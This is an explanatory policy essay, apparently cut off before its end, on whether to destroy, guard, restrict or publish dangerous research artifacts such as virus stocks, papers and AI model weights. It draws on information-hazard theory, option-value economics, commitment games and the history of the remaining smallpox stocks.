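# Destroying or Safeguarding Dangerous Research: Samples, Papers and AI Models

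## What are dangerous research artifacts, and what can be done with them?

A dangerous research artifact is a research product that could enable serious harm, such as a stock of virus, a detailed paper, a dataset, a program or a trained AI model. Its holders can destroy it, keep it under guard, share it with a few people, publish part of it or give it to everyone. Governments, journals and companies have all faced this choice. It arose over the last stocks of variola virus, which causes smallpox, and again in 2011 and 2012 over two papers on the H5N1 bird flu virus. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on biology with possible harmful uses, reviewed both papers. Since 2019 AI developers have faced the same choice over models they decided to hold back.

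Much of what can be done with a dangerous research artifact depends on its physical form. The artifact might be a frozen vial of virus, the methods section of a paper, or a file of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model).

Copying a vial of virus means growing more virus, which takes a laboratory, materials and people who know how. A thief has to get into the building, or already work there, and carry a sample out. Because virus multiplies, a small amount is enough, and a count of the tubes in the freezer may not reveal the theft. An infected worker can also carry virus out by accident. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (Resnik, 2024) recounts that the SARS virus escaped twice from a Beijing laboratory during the epidemic of 2003–2004, infecting nine people and killing one. A vial of virus is comparatively easy to destroy with heat, and witnesses can watch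 it being done.

Anyone who can open a paper's methods section can copy it for free, and a thief leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. Co-authors, reviewers and editors have copies before the journal publishes the paper. These copies make accidental loss unlikely and deliberate destruction very hard, because an author who deletes every copy on the laboratory's machines still cannot delete the others.

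A model's weights can be copied like any other file, and whoever has them can run and alter the model without understanding how it works. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, describes weights as months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing in compact, executable form, which a competitor can reuse at negligible cost after a theft. The largest models still need substantial hardware and expertise, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, and this concentrates their misuse among well-resourced groups. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks defending weights against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security, because even advanced protective hardware depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. The *International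 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but such a theft may be harder to notice than that of a vial, because the original file stays in place. Deletion works only while every copy, including backups, is on machines the developer controls.

### Four carriers of dangerous knowledge

Dangerous research can be carried in people's skills, as well as in physical samples, written or digital records and trained AI models. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and written instructions do not fully convey. It takes time to teach. A rival cannot steal it but can hire someone who has it. No order can destroy it, but it fades when people retire or stop practicing. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) notes that the scientific literature seldom records this knowledge,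 and suggests that its absence may be an important barrier to misuse.

Official definitions of biosecurity already cover more than physical samples. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines it as the protection and control of biological agents, data, equipment, skills and information to prevent their theft, loss, misuse or release. Biosafety is the narrower task of containing accidents.

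Dangerous research can pass from one form to another, as when a written record is used to make a physical sample. Among the troubling papers of the early 2000s, Resnik lists a study that showed how to make poliovirus from sequence data and mail-order supplies. AI models may also supply some of the skill such work requires. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI ran before it released an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in August 2025. On questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the best models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Such tests can't show what a novice could do in a lab. Still, a holder who destroys a sample has to consider whether people could recreate it using the surviving records, models and expertise.

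### Dual use and information hazards

Most of these artifacts have both beneficial and harmful uses, which makes them dual use. WHO applies the term to the knowledge, methods and products of legitimate, peaceful research that someone could use to cause harm.

A mousepox experiment, which Lewis and colleagues use as a case study, shows how closely the helpful and harmful uses of research can be linked. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that their altered mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone would alter smallpox in the same way. The Australian government judged it safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without recognizing the danger. Some experts later thought publication had helped, since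 the paper showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard term for the danger in such a paper. An information hazard, as Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it, is a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of its spreading, when the information may cause harm or help someone cause it. The word "true" sets the concept apart from worries about falsehood and propaganda. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by how the information travels, and three of his types matter for research artifacts:

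- A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb.
- An idea hazard lies in a general thought that a capable reader can work out alone. Merely showing that something is possible can be enough to set others to work on it.
- An attention hazard arises when someone points to material that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search among them; a loud warning shortens the search.

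These distinctions explain why a remedy can leave one hazard in place or create another. Cutting the details from a paper reduces the data hazard but leaves the idea in print. A clumsy attempt to suppress the whole paper can create an attention hazard, because an adversary who learns of the attempt may infer that the information is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom also writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because ignorance has dangers too, and they are often larger.

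Lewis and colleagues argue that information is increasingly the main security concern in biology, while protective practice still centers on physical material. Locking samples in a freezer does not stop dangerous information from spreading through a preprint.

### The range of choices

The table runs from the most restrictive choice to the most open.

| Choice | What the holder does | What can be undone | Who bears the risk | What is lost |
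|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Deliberately eliminates every copy it controls | Nothing, if no one else has a copy | People who later need a test, treatment or defense that depended on it | Future uses, and the means to recheck old results |
| Secured retention | Keeps the artifact under guard, with limits on who may use it and for what | Everything, until a theft or escape: the holder can still destroy or release | Staff and neighbors first, then anyone an escape could reach | Wide use and outside scrutiny, plus the yearly cost of guarding |
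| Managed access | Gives withheld material only to applicants who pass a check and accept conditions | Future grants of access; copies already handed over may never come back | The public, which depends on the care of every recipient | Speed, and the work of capable people who fail the check or never apply |
| Partial withholding | Publishes the main finding without the details that would help someone misuse it | The withholding, since the details can come out later; the finding cannot go back | The public, if a skilled reader fills the gap; also anyone waiting for a countermeasure | Full replication and some defensive research |
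| Staged release | Releases in steps, so that the effects of one can inform the next | The steps not yet taken | Early users and the people their use affects | Time, for everyone further back in the line |
| Full publication | Gives the artifact to everyone | Nothing | Everyone, including people who had no say | The power to monitor, correct or withdraw it |

Holders often combine these options. A journal can withhold details from print and offer them through managed access. An AI developer can begin a staged release with a defender-first window, a period when selected defenders can use the model before the public can.

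The drawbacks in the last column are easy to underrate. In 2013 researchers reported what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution. According to Lewis and colleagues, this severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin did work, so withholding the sequence had probably prolonged a false alarm.

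WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that there is no international standard for analyzing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, and that journals' checks are voluntary and uneven.

### Both ends are irreversible

Neither destruction nor publication can be undone, though destruction seems cautious and publication bold. People who destroy the last copy can't restore it just by changing their minds, and no one can recall a text or file that strangers have saved.

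A developer loses control of an AI model when its weights become public. Zhang explains that while users reach a model through the developer's own service, the developer can update its safety filters, cut off accounts, watch for abuse or shut the system down. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer do any of this, and a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the resulting risks cross borders, so one company's decision affects countries that had no part in it.

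Destroying an artifact for good requires every holder to give up its copy, while any one holder can publish it. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, warns that a single well-meaning scientist can irretrievably release a technological information hazard. Artifacts with several holders therefore tend to be released unless something prevents it.

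Secured retention keeps both destruction and release possible. A guarded vial can still be incinerated next year, and guarded model weights can still be published. This flexibility has option value, the extra worth of a choice that can be changed after more is learned. But the risk of escape or theft recurs every year that the holder puts off a decision. If the chance of an escape or theft is a constant $p$ each year, the chance of at least one in $n$ years is $1-(1-p)^n$. At an illustrative rate of 1 percent a year, that is 26 percent over thirty years and 63 percent over a century. Better security lowers $p$, and neglect raises it.

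### One copy, the last copy, or none at all

Destroying a dangerous research artifact can mean disposing of one copy or of the last one. A laboratory that destroys one of many stocks removes one place from which the material could escape, and science loses little because other laboratories still have theirs. Destroying the last copy is irreversible, and it requires knowing that no others exist. Even an honest inventory of samples can miss a forgotten box, and it is nearly impossible to be certain about text or model weights that have ever left the institution.

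Quiet disposal also keeps other researchers from learning about a hazard. According to Lewis and colleagues, stories circulated after the mousepox paper about researchers who got a surprising and potentially hazardous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. If the stories are true, those researchers still had the idea and the skill, and the next team to plan the same experiment had no warning.

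Never creating the artifact avoids the problem of stray copies. The United States Government (2026) adopted this approach for part of biology on July 20, 2026, in a policy that replaced its 2024 rules on dual-use research. The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in listed ways and could have serious consequences for society, including information hazards. The ban covers remaking an eradicated or extinct agent and creating mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of life's ordinary molecules. Borderline proposals go to an independent review body. The policy does not generally prohibit purely computational work, and stopping privately funded research would need further legislation.

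Refusing to fund a hazardous experiment also gives up its benefits, whereas review beforehand can sometimes keep the benefits while avoiding the hazard. Esvelt's example is horsepox, a relative of smallpox that a team assembled from synthetic DNA and published in 2018. He argues that if other experts had known of the plan, they could have suggested testing horsepox as a vaccine and publishing the results without mentioning where the virus came from, or demonstrating the assembly technique on a virus of similar size with no especially deadly relative. Such advice has to come before the experiment, when declining to make the virus sacrifices only the knowledge it would have yielded and the decision can still be changed. Even then, another laboratory with the same idea and no one to consult could still make the virus.

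## When is it worth keeping the choice open?

Option value comes from environmental economics, where two 1974 papers developed the idea for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, objected that studies of pollution treated uncertain outcomes as certain. They showed that in some important cases uncertainty lowers the net benefit of an activity that harms the environment, so an efficient policy would restrict the activity somewhat.

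Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who replaces every uncertain benefit with its average and then compares totals will choose the irreversible option too often. Henry proved this even for a risk-neutral planner, who judges gambles only by their average result. The averages leave out the planner's ability to respond to later information, which depends on the forest still being there.

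Fifteen years later, Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the model in a simpler form. The owner of a wild tract can develop it now or later, and development is permanent. The owner knows this period's benefits, but next period's depend on an unknown $\theta$, such as whether a plant on the land proves valuable. Write $B_1(0)$ for this period's benefit from wild land, and $B_2(0,\theta)$ and $B_2(1,\theta)$ for next period's benefits from wild and developed land. If no news will arrive, leaving the land wild for now is worth

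$$V^*(0)=B_1(0)+\max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\;E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}.$$

If the owner will learn $\theta$ before choosing again, it is worth

$$\hat V(0)=B_1(0)+E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\;B_2(1,\theta)\}].$$

The two formulas differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. With news, the owner can pick the better use in each case, which can never do worse than picking the use that is better on average, as the owner must without news. Option value is the difference, $\hat V(0)-V^*(0)$. News adds nothing to the value of land that the owner has already developed.

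Fisher and Hanemann illustrate option value with a wild perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Using partly hypothetical figures, they put the expected future benefits of developing its habitat at $3.111 billion and those of preserving it at $0.763 billion. The option value was still $0.328 billion, so development should wait unless its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

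People seem to follow this logic at least roughly. In a laboratory test, *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will take a less irreversible position today. However, the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary values correctly.

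### A two-period example

Unlike keeping a forest, keeping a dangerous research artifact can hurt people. Suppose, as an invented example, that keeping the artifact in secure storage carries an expected leak harm of 3 units per period (the harm a leak would do, multiplied by its probability). After one period, the holder learns whether the artifact is useful. The probability that it is useful is 0.2, in which case it is worth 20 units.

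| Choice | If the artifact is useful (0.2) | If it is useless (0.8) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep for both periods regardless | 20 − 6 = 14 | −6 | −2 |
| Keep for one period, then decide | 20 − 6 = 14 | −3 | 0.4 |

A holder who compares only the two fixed plans will destroy the artifact, because destroying it is worth 0 and keeping it permanently is worth −2. Keeping it for one period and then deciding is worth more than either plan.

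The option is worth 2.4 by Fisher and Hanemann's definition, the difference between 0.4 and −2. All of that value comes from avoiding the second period's leak harm by destroying the artifact in the four cases out of five where it is useless (0.8 × 3 = 2.4). Keeping the artifact is better than destroying it now only because the holder is prepared to destroy it later. The OECD chapter instead compares keeping the option open with the best fixed plan, which gives a gain of 0.4. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a holder deciding whether to destroy the artifact today.

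Now suppose the holder can remake the artifact for 5 if it turns out to be useful. Destroying it now avoids the first period's leak harm in every case and adds only the cost of remaking it in one case out of five. The expected value of destroying it is 0.2 × (20 − 5 − 3) = 2.4, well above that of keeping it. Destruction remains the better choice until remaking costs 15. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, as the OECD chapter notes of forests, which can grow back in a different form.

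The other weak point is the later decision. Suppose the holder, or whoever is in charge by then, destroys a useless artifact on schedule only with probability $d$. Retention is then worth $0.4-2.4(1-d)$, which is positive only if $d$ exceeds about 83 percent. An institution with a one-in-four chance of failing to destroy a useless artifact on schedule, whether through reluctance or lost records, should destroy it now.

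The answer also has to arrive on time. If the waiting period settles nothing, the holder will keep the artifact for another period, because 0.2 × 20 − 3 is still positive, and will end up with the plan worth −2. So even if the holder is certain to act on an answer, the probability of getting one must also exceed 83 percent. When both getting an answer and acting on it are uncertain, the product of their probabilities must exceed 83 percent. If each is 90 percent likely, the product is 81 percent, and destruction is slightly better. If the answer is certain to come but takes two periods instead of one, waiting subtracts 6 and the decision is worth only 3.4.

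### How small yearly risks add up

Holders often keep dangerous material for decades. If the risk of a leak each year is $p$, the risk over $n$ years is $1-(1-p)^n$. A yearly risk of 0.2 percent becomes about 9.5 percent over fifty years, and a yearly risk of 1 percent becomes about 39 percent. These yearly rates are illustrative, not measured. To keep the fifty-year risk to 1 percent, a holder would need a yearly risk of about 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. If two sites each have a yearly risk of 0.2 percent, the chance that at least one leaks within fifty years is about 18 percent.

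The formula assumes that the yearly risk stays constant and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. Neither is quite true of a real laboratory or server. Guards can grow bored, budgets can shrink, and a near miss can lead to better locks. A long record without leaks is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A holder with a yearly risk of 1 percent has about a 60 percent chance of going fifty years without a leak, compared with 90 percent for a holder with a yearly risk of 0.2 percent. Fifty years without a leak therefore multiplies the odds that a holder's risk is 0.2 percent rather than 1 percent by only about 1.5.

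A board that renews storage every year considers a 0.2 percent risk of a leak each time, but never the 9.5 percent risk that accumulates over fifty years. Fifty renewals can be justified if each year of retention is worth more than its own leak risk, but it is a mistake to justify them all with the same hoped-for discovery. If the discovery hasn't come after thirty years, the board should probably lower its estimate of the chance that it will come next year, which weakens the case for another renewal.

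### What waiting can teach

The land model assumes that the owner gets new information whether or not they develop the land, which Fisher and Hanemann call a very important assumption. It fits a wild plant, whose value researchers learn by studying it, and a virus stock, if the question is whether the stock can help test a drug. It fits publication and model release less well, because some effects appear only once outsiders have the paper or model.

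Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* examines the extreme case in which only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, brings new information. The argument for waiting can then fail, because a holder who waits learns nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* defends the older result, finding that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognize, provided that information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker becomes more flexible.

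In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both ways of learning. In their model, a company learns about a technology by scaling it up, which it cannot undo, and by letting time pass, which delays the gains. Holding back now preserves the option of halting later. The regulator worries that the company takes more risk than society would like, and does not know what the company has privately learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator revises as it learns more. If even a risk-loving company goes slower than the cap, it may well have learned something discouraging, so the regulator has no reason to hurry it.

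Staged release follows similar reasoning. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a developer that first offers a model through its own servers, to trusted partners or the public, and looks for dangerous features. The developer publishes the weights only if it is confident they pose minimal systemic risk. This lets it learn from real use while it can still update or withdraw the model.

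Learning carries its own risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models pauses in AI development, weighs the future hazard that safety research removes against the hazard people face while the research goes on. Learning first is best if research is equally productive at every stage and its lessons carry over fully to later models. Neither condition is guaranteed. Safety research may be more productive with stronger models, which favors learning later, and lessons from today's model may not apply well to its successors. If half of what researchers know still applies after each unit of progress in capability, only a quarter applies after two. A developer that keeps an old model for study should consider how much of what it learns will apply to the next one.

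*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies the mathematics of options to the commercial timing of AI releases. In the model, a firm privately observes its technical and reputational standing, which drifts up and down at random. It can pay for a cheap, reversible "patch", such as fine-tuning or a price change, or for a costly and less reversible "pivot" to a new base model. Because each step has a fixed cost, the firm waits until its standing crosses a threshold, patching at the lower one and pivoting at the upper one. The firm also controls how often it publishes performance and safety results, and it does best to announce a short pause in publishing around each threshold. The theory predicts fewer disclosures just before a major release and a burst at the release itself, but Buhai has not yet tested this on data.

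Buhai's model connects reversibility to debt. Debt can delay a pivot, but the resulting loss is at most a new owner's expected cost of making the switch after a takeover. Debt does not distort the timing of a patch that a new owner could make for free. Buhai therefore proposes that regulators certify how quickly and cleanly a firm can roll back a release. This is sensible for hosted models, but Buhai counts only the value to the firm and its customers, and leaves out harm to third parties, theft of weights and open release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that releasing weights openly is irreversible. A rollback certificate would not help in that case. The model is more useful for explaining why companies release in bursts than for deciding whether a dangerous model should stay locked up.

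### Destruction as commitment

Flexibility can also be a weakness, as the economist Thomas Schelling showed in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He studied tactics whose essence is "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so a seller who sees the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

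Destroying a dangerous artifact can work in a similar way. It binds successors, who may have worse judgment than the present holder or a budget that depends on the collection. It also removes temptation. A government losing a war might reconsider its promise never to use a virus as a weapon, and a company close to bankruptcy might sell model weights it had sworn to guard. If doubts like these put the holder below the 83 percent threshold in the example, it does better to destroy the artifact than to leave the decision to its successors.

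A promise to destroy something later is much weaker than destroying it now, because the promise can be renegotiated. Schelling points out that the seller of the house could find the third party and pay them to release the buyer from the bet. If everyone with a stake in a commitment can negotiate together, they can agree to drop it. Governments that set a date for destruction can likewise agree to postpone it, as they have repeatedly done with the last smallpox stocks.

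Koh and Sanguanmoo quote an older version of this argument, about machines. In 1872 the novelist Samuel Butler feared that machines were advancing too quickly, and he wanted people to check the movement "while we can still check it" by destroying the more advanced ones. The option to destroy later is worth little if the power to destroy is likely to disappear. Koh and Sanguanmoo reject Butler's remedy because nobody yet knows whether the machines are dangerous. They look for a rule that a regulator would still want to follow when the time came, so that it wouldn't have to bind itself in advance. In their model, the adaptive speed limit is the only such rule that also gives the best worst-case guarantee. It is a useful alternative to destruction for technology still under development, but less useful for a sample already in a freezer, where there is no growth to limit.

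Destruction can also reassure rivals. Suppose that 15 of the artifact's 20 units of value lie in defending against a rival's copy. If the rival verifiably destroys its copy, the artifact is worth only 5 when useful, and keeping it while waiting to decide yields −3 + 0.2 × (5 − 3), or −2.6. The holder then has a good reason to destroy its own copy. But one side has to go first. Schelling's buyer made a sacrifice that forced the seller to give way, and a government in this position can't force its rival in the same way. If it destroys its stock unconditionally, it may lose something it could have traded for the destruction of the rival's.

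### Hidden copies

Schelling argued that this tactic gives up flexibility needlessly unless the other side can see and understand the commitment. That condition is hard to meet by destroying samples, because inspectors can watch a vial burn but can't confirm that there isn't another. A cheating government would stage the same burning as an honest one, so a rival learns very little from it about hidden copies.

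Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first player's move eliminates the advantage of moving first. The same reasoning applies to destroying a dangerous stock. A rival who was certain the stock was gone would dismiss any sign of a surviving copy as a false alarm. The holder could then keep a copy without consequences, so a rival who understands this has no grounds for certainty.

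Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on excluding strategies in which players randomize. If players can randomize and the noise is small, there is always an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. *The Fragility of Commitment* raises a different problem. In many standard games, if the second player must pay even a little to observe the first player's move, the payoffs are the same as if the move were invisible. Commitment regains its value when the players are not perfectly rational, and real governments surely aren't. I don't think these results prove that verified destruction is worthless.

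 They do suggest that reassurance depends on inspections that are cheap, accurate and repeated, and that a single witnessed burning will not supply it.

Even if no rival believes an artifact has been destroyed, destroying it can still remove temptation and prevent successors from using it, as long as they have no other copy. A forgotten copy is worse than a known one in that nobody is guarding it. A copy in a rival's hands can strengthen the case for retention. If it raises the chance that the holder will need the artifact for defense from 0.2 to 0.3, the value of keeping the artifact and deciding later rises from 0.4 to 2.1. AI models raise the further problem of substitutes. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability.

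### When expected values mislead

Small errors in the estimates can reverse the example's answer. If expected leak harm is $c$ per period, keeping the artifact and then deciding yields $4-1.2c$, which is negative once $c$ passes 3.33. The decision reverses if the harm is 11 percent higher than estimated, if the chance of usefulness is 17 percent instead of 20, or if the artifact's value is 17 instead of 20. Nobody can estimate the harm from a pandemic or a stolen AI model that precisely.

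An expected harm of 3 can also describe very different dangers, such as a 3 percent chance of losing 100 units or a one-in-a-million chance of losing 3 million. Experience will gradually correct a bad estimate of the 3 percent, but it will probably never correct the one in a million. If the true chance of the larger loss is one in 100,000, the expected harm is 30 and retention is a terrible bet. A society can also recover from losing 100 units and try again, but it may not recover from losing 3 million.

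Worst-case reasoning can favor destroying an artifact if it could cause a catastrophe, or keeping it if there is a small chance that it will one day help to stop one. The OECD chapter describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable and the warming that follows from delay may be irreversible. If the holder considers only the worst case, the decision depends on which imagined disaster is larger, however unlikely it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo's worst-case guarantee is narrower. It covers what a company might know or want, but still relies on a prior estimate of whether the technology is dangerous.

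The OECD chapter suggests that when nobody knows the probabilities, waiting may still help if it reveals something about them. A holder can make that a condition of keeping the artifact by naming the study that would settle the question and its due date. Better security helps under a wide range of estimates. If the expected leak harm is 3 per period, halving it raises the value of keeping the artifact and deciding later from 0.4 to 2.2, so better security is worth up to 1.8. If the true harm is 6, keeping the artifact is worth −3.2 and the holder should destroy it. Halving the harm raises the value of keeping it to 0.4, and since destroying it is worth 0, better security is worth only 0.4.

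## Why do the last smallpox stocks still exist?

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). WHO led the vaccination campaign that ended it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, declared the disease eradicated. Two laboratories still hold the virus, although the Assembly decided in 1996 that they should destroy it.

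### The Birmingham infection

The last known smallpox outbreak began at the University of Birmingham in England, where Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked one floor above the virologist Henry Bedson's smallpox laboratory. She fell ill in August 1978 and died on September 11. Her mother caught the disease and recovered. Bedson died by suicide during the outbreak.

A government inquiry under the microbiologist Reginald Shooter concluded that the virus came from Bedson's laboratory, which had been working with a matching strain shortly before Parker became ill. The investigators thought air had probably carried the virus up a service duct to a room where Parker made telephone calls. Safety inspectors prosecuted the university, and at the 1979 trial defense experts disputed that enough virus could have traveled that way. The court acquitted the university. Parker could also have picked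 up the virus from a person or object that had been in the laboratory, and nobody has proved which route it took.

Laboratories couldn't block an escape route that no one had identified, so the most reliable way to prevent a repeat was to have fewer laboratories holding the virus. Parker had also been vaccinated against smallpox twelve years earlier. Countries had stopped routine vaccination by the early 1980s, so most people alive today have never been vaccinated. If the virus escaped now, the population would have far less immunity than Birmingham's did.

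### Two repositories and three missed dates

Dozens of laboratories held variola virus in the 1970s. WHO asked them to destroy their stocks or send them to a few well-guarded centers, and Parker's death made the request harder to refuse. By 1983, the known stocks were held in only two countries, according to a timeline in the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024). One collection is at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow until 1994, when Russia moved it to VECTOR, a Siberian virology center that had worked on biological weapons in Soviet times. The two collections hold hundreds of samples. *Are We There Yet?* (Damon, Damaso and McFadden, 2014) describes the consolidation as voluntary, which meant that WHO had to trust each government's assurance that it had kept nothing back.

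In 1986 a WHO expert committee recommended destroying the remaining smallpox stocks, and the first deadline was December 31, 1993. Sandakhchiev, in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, recalls great pressure during the Cold War for an agreement to destroy the stocks, to build confidence between the superpowers. US and Russian scientists wanted to sequence the virus's genome first. They had a full sequence by 1994, but the deadline had already passed.

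In September 1994 the committee's ten members unanimously backed destruction again. Kreeger reports in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* that they thought the danger of biological warfare or an accidental outbreak outweighed the benefits to science, especially since researchers had alternatives to live virus. Bernard Fields, who headed microbiology at Harvard Medical School, objected to destroying "an extremely precious resource". Other opponents hoped that the smallpox genome would help fight HIV. That was a better argument for sequencing the virus than for keeping it, and no HIV treatment has come from the genome.

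The Assembly adopted the committee's recommendation in 1996 and set a second deadline, June 30, 1999. Before that date, Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons program, publicly described how the program had produced smallpox virus in bulk. The US Institute of Medicine reported in 1999 that scientists would need live virus to develop new antiviral drugs. The Assembly moved the deadline to the end of 2002. *Strengthening national preparedness for smallpox* (LeDuc and Jahrling, 2001) reported that the diagnosis and treatment of smallpox had not changed in twenty years, and that the United States had 15.4 million doses of vaccine for more than 280 million people. Peter Jahrling, then a US Army virologist, became one of the most persistent advocates of keeping the virus.

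After the September 11, 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, governments took smallpox terrorism more seriously. In May 2002 the Assembly dropped the third deadline without setting a fourth. Its resolution, which the National Library of Medicine's *Smallpox* site reproduces, allowed "further, temporary, retention" for research that was to be "outcome-oriented and time-limited". The Assembly would propose a new date once the research results allowed consensus on one.

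This reversed the default. Before 2002, the two laboratories were supposed to destroy the virus on a fixed date unless the Assembly voted for a delay. Afterward they could keep it until the Assembly agreed on a date, and a few determined members could prevent consensus. WHO could not have forced them to destroy it anyway, because Assembly resolutions do not bind governments and the United States and Russia own the freezers.

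In 2007 the Assembly ordered a major review of the research for its 2011 meeting. The United States and Russia then asked for five more years, but Iran and other countries objected. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), the Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed and that it needed to agree on a date, but only when crucial research permitted. It returned to the subject in 2014 without setting a date. In 2016 it asked for another review of research needs because advances in synthetic biology had made it possible to create the virus from public information.

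By this point the delays had produced plenty of information but no decision, and the record up to 2016 is consistent with both sides' accounts. Supporters of destruction can reasonably say that a temporary exception was made permanent by the countries that benefited from it. Supporters of retention can answer that the facts kept changing, from Alibek's disclosures to the 2001 attacks to synthetic biology, and that a government would have been foolish to ignore them to meet a destruction deadline.

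### The case for destruction

D. A. Henderson, who had directed the eradication campaign, was the best-known advocate of destroying the stocks. He argued that scientists did not need the live virus to protect the public, and that once the official stocks were gone, the world could treat possessing it as a crime against humanity.

Henderson's first argument is correct for vaccines, which contain vaccinia, a milder relative of variola, and have never required variola to make. His second argument is weaker, because WHO's rules already recognize only two legitimate holders, and a secret stock anywhere else violates them. Destroying the official stocks would end the exception for those two holders, but it would not reveal any secret stocks.

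The exception still has a political drawback. In *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, Lane (2011) warns that terrorists or rogue states might cite American and Russian possession to justify their own weapons, and says the two countries have "lost the moral high ground". Lane also argues that if the official stocks no longer existed, everyone would know that a new case of smallpox was deliberate. The discovery of forgotten live vials in Maryland three years later undermined this argument, because a worker who broke such a vial could start an outbreak by accident.

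A more recent opinion article, The Scientist's *Destroy All Samples of the Smallpox Virus*, calls the Atlanta samples secure but says that keeping them exposes the United States to disinformation. Its example is a false rumor that the international outbreak of mpox (formerly monkeypox), a milder relative of smallpox, came from laboratories in Ukraine. That rumor spread even though Ukraine has no official smallpox stock, so destroying the Atlanta samples would deprive propagandists of one true detail but seems unlikely to stop such rumors.

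The danger of an accident remains the strongest reason to destroy the virus. Edward Hammond, a researcher on biological weapons policy, called for destruction in the *BMJ* in 2011, shortly before the Assembly met. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox from either repository since the consolidation, but a few decades without a leak are only weak evidence of safety, and a single escape could do enormous harm. Even a very small risk is therefore too much if the stocks have no important use.

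An expert review that WHO commissioned in 2010 supported this position, concluding, according to Asher, that the stocks serve no essential public health purpose. Damon and colleagues, who favor retention, concede that by 2014 most members of WHO's review groups leaned toward ending research with the live virus. But they object to the standard WHO used, which interpreted "essential for public health" to mean applied work on drugs, vaccines and tests, and so excluded basic research from the start.

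### The case for retention

Kathleen Sebelius, then the US health secretary, defended the American position in *The New York Times* in April 2011. She argued that nobody could be sure that all other samples were gone, because someone might have hidden or forgotten one. In her view, destroying the official samples before better drugs and vaccines were ready was riskier than keeping them, which carried only a tiny risk.

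The worry about hidden virus has some basis. A US intelligence assessment holds that Russia probably keeps some smallpox virus for military use, according to *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), a *New York Times* article reposted by the site Talk With Rattan. But a hidden stock is first a reason to have vaccines, drugs and tests, and a reason to keep live virus only if developing them requires it. An outbreak would also give laboratories all the live virus they wanted, but by then patients would already be waiting for a drug that nobody had checked against the real virus.

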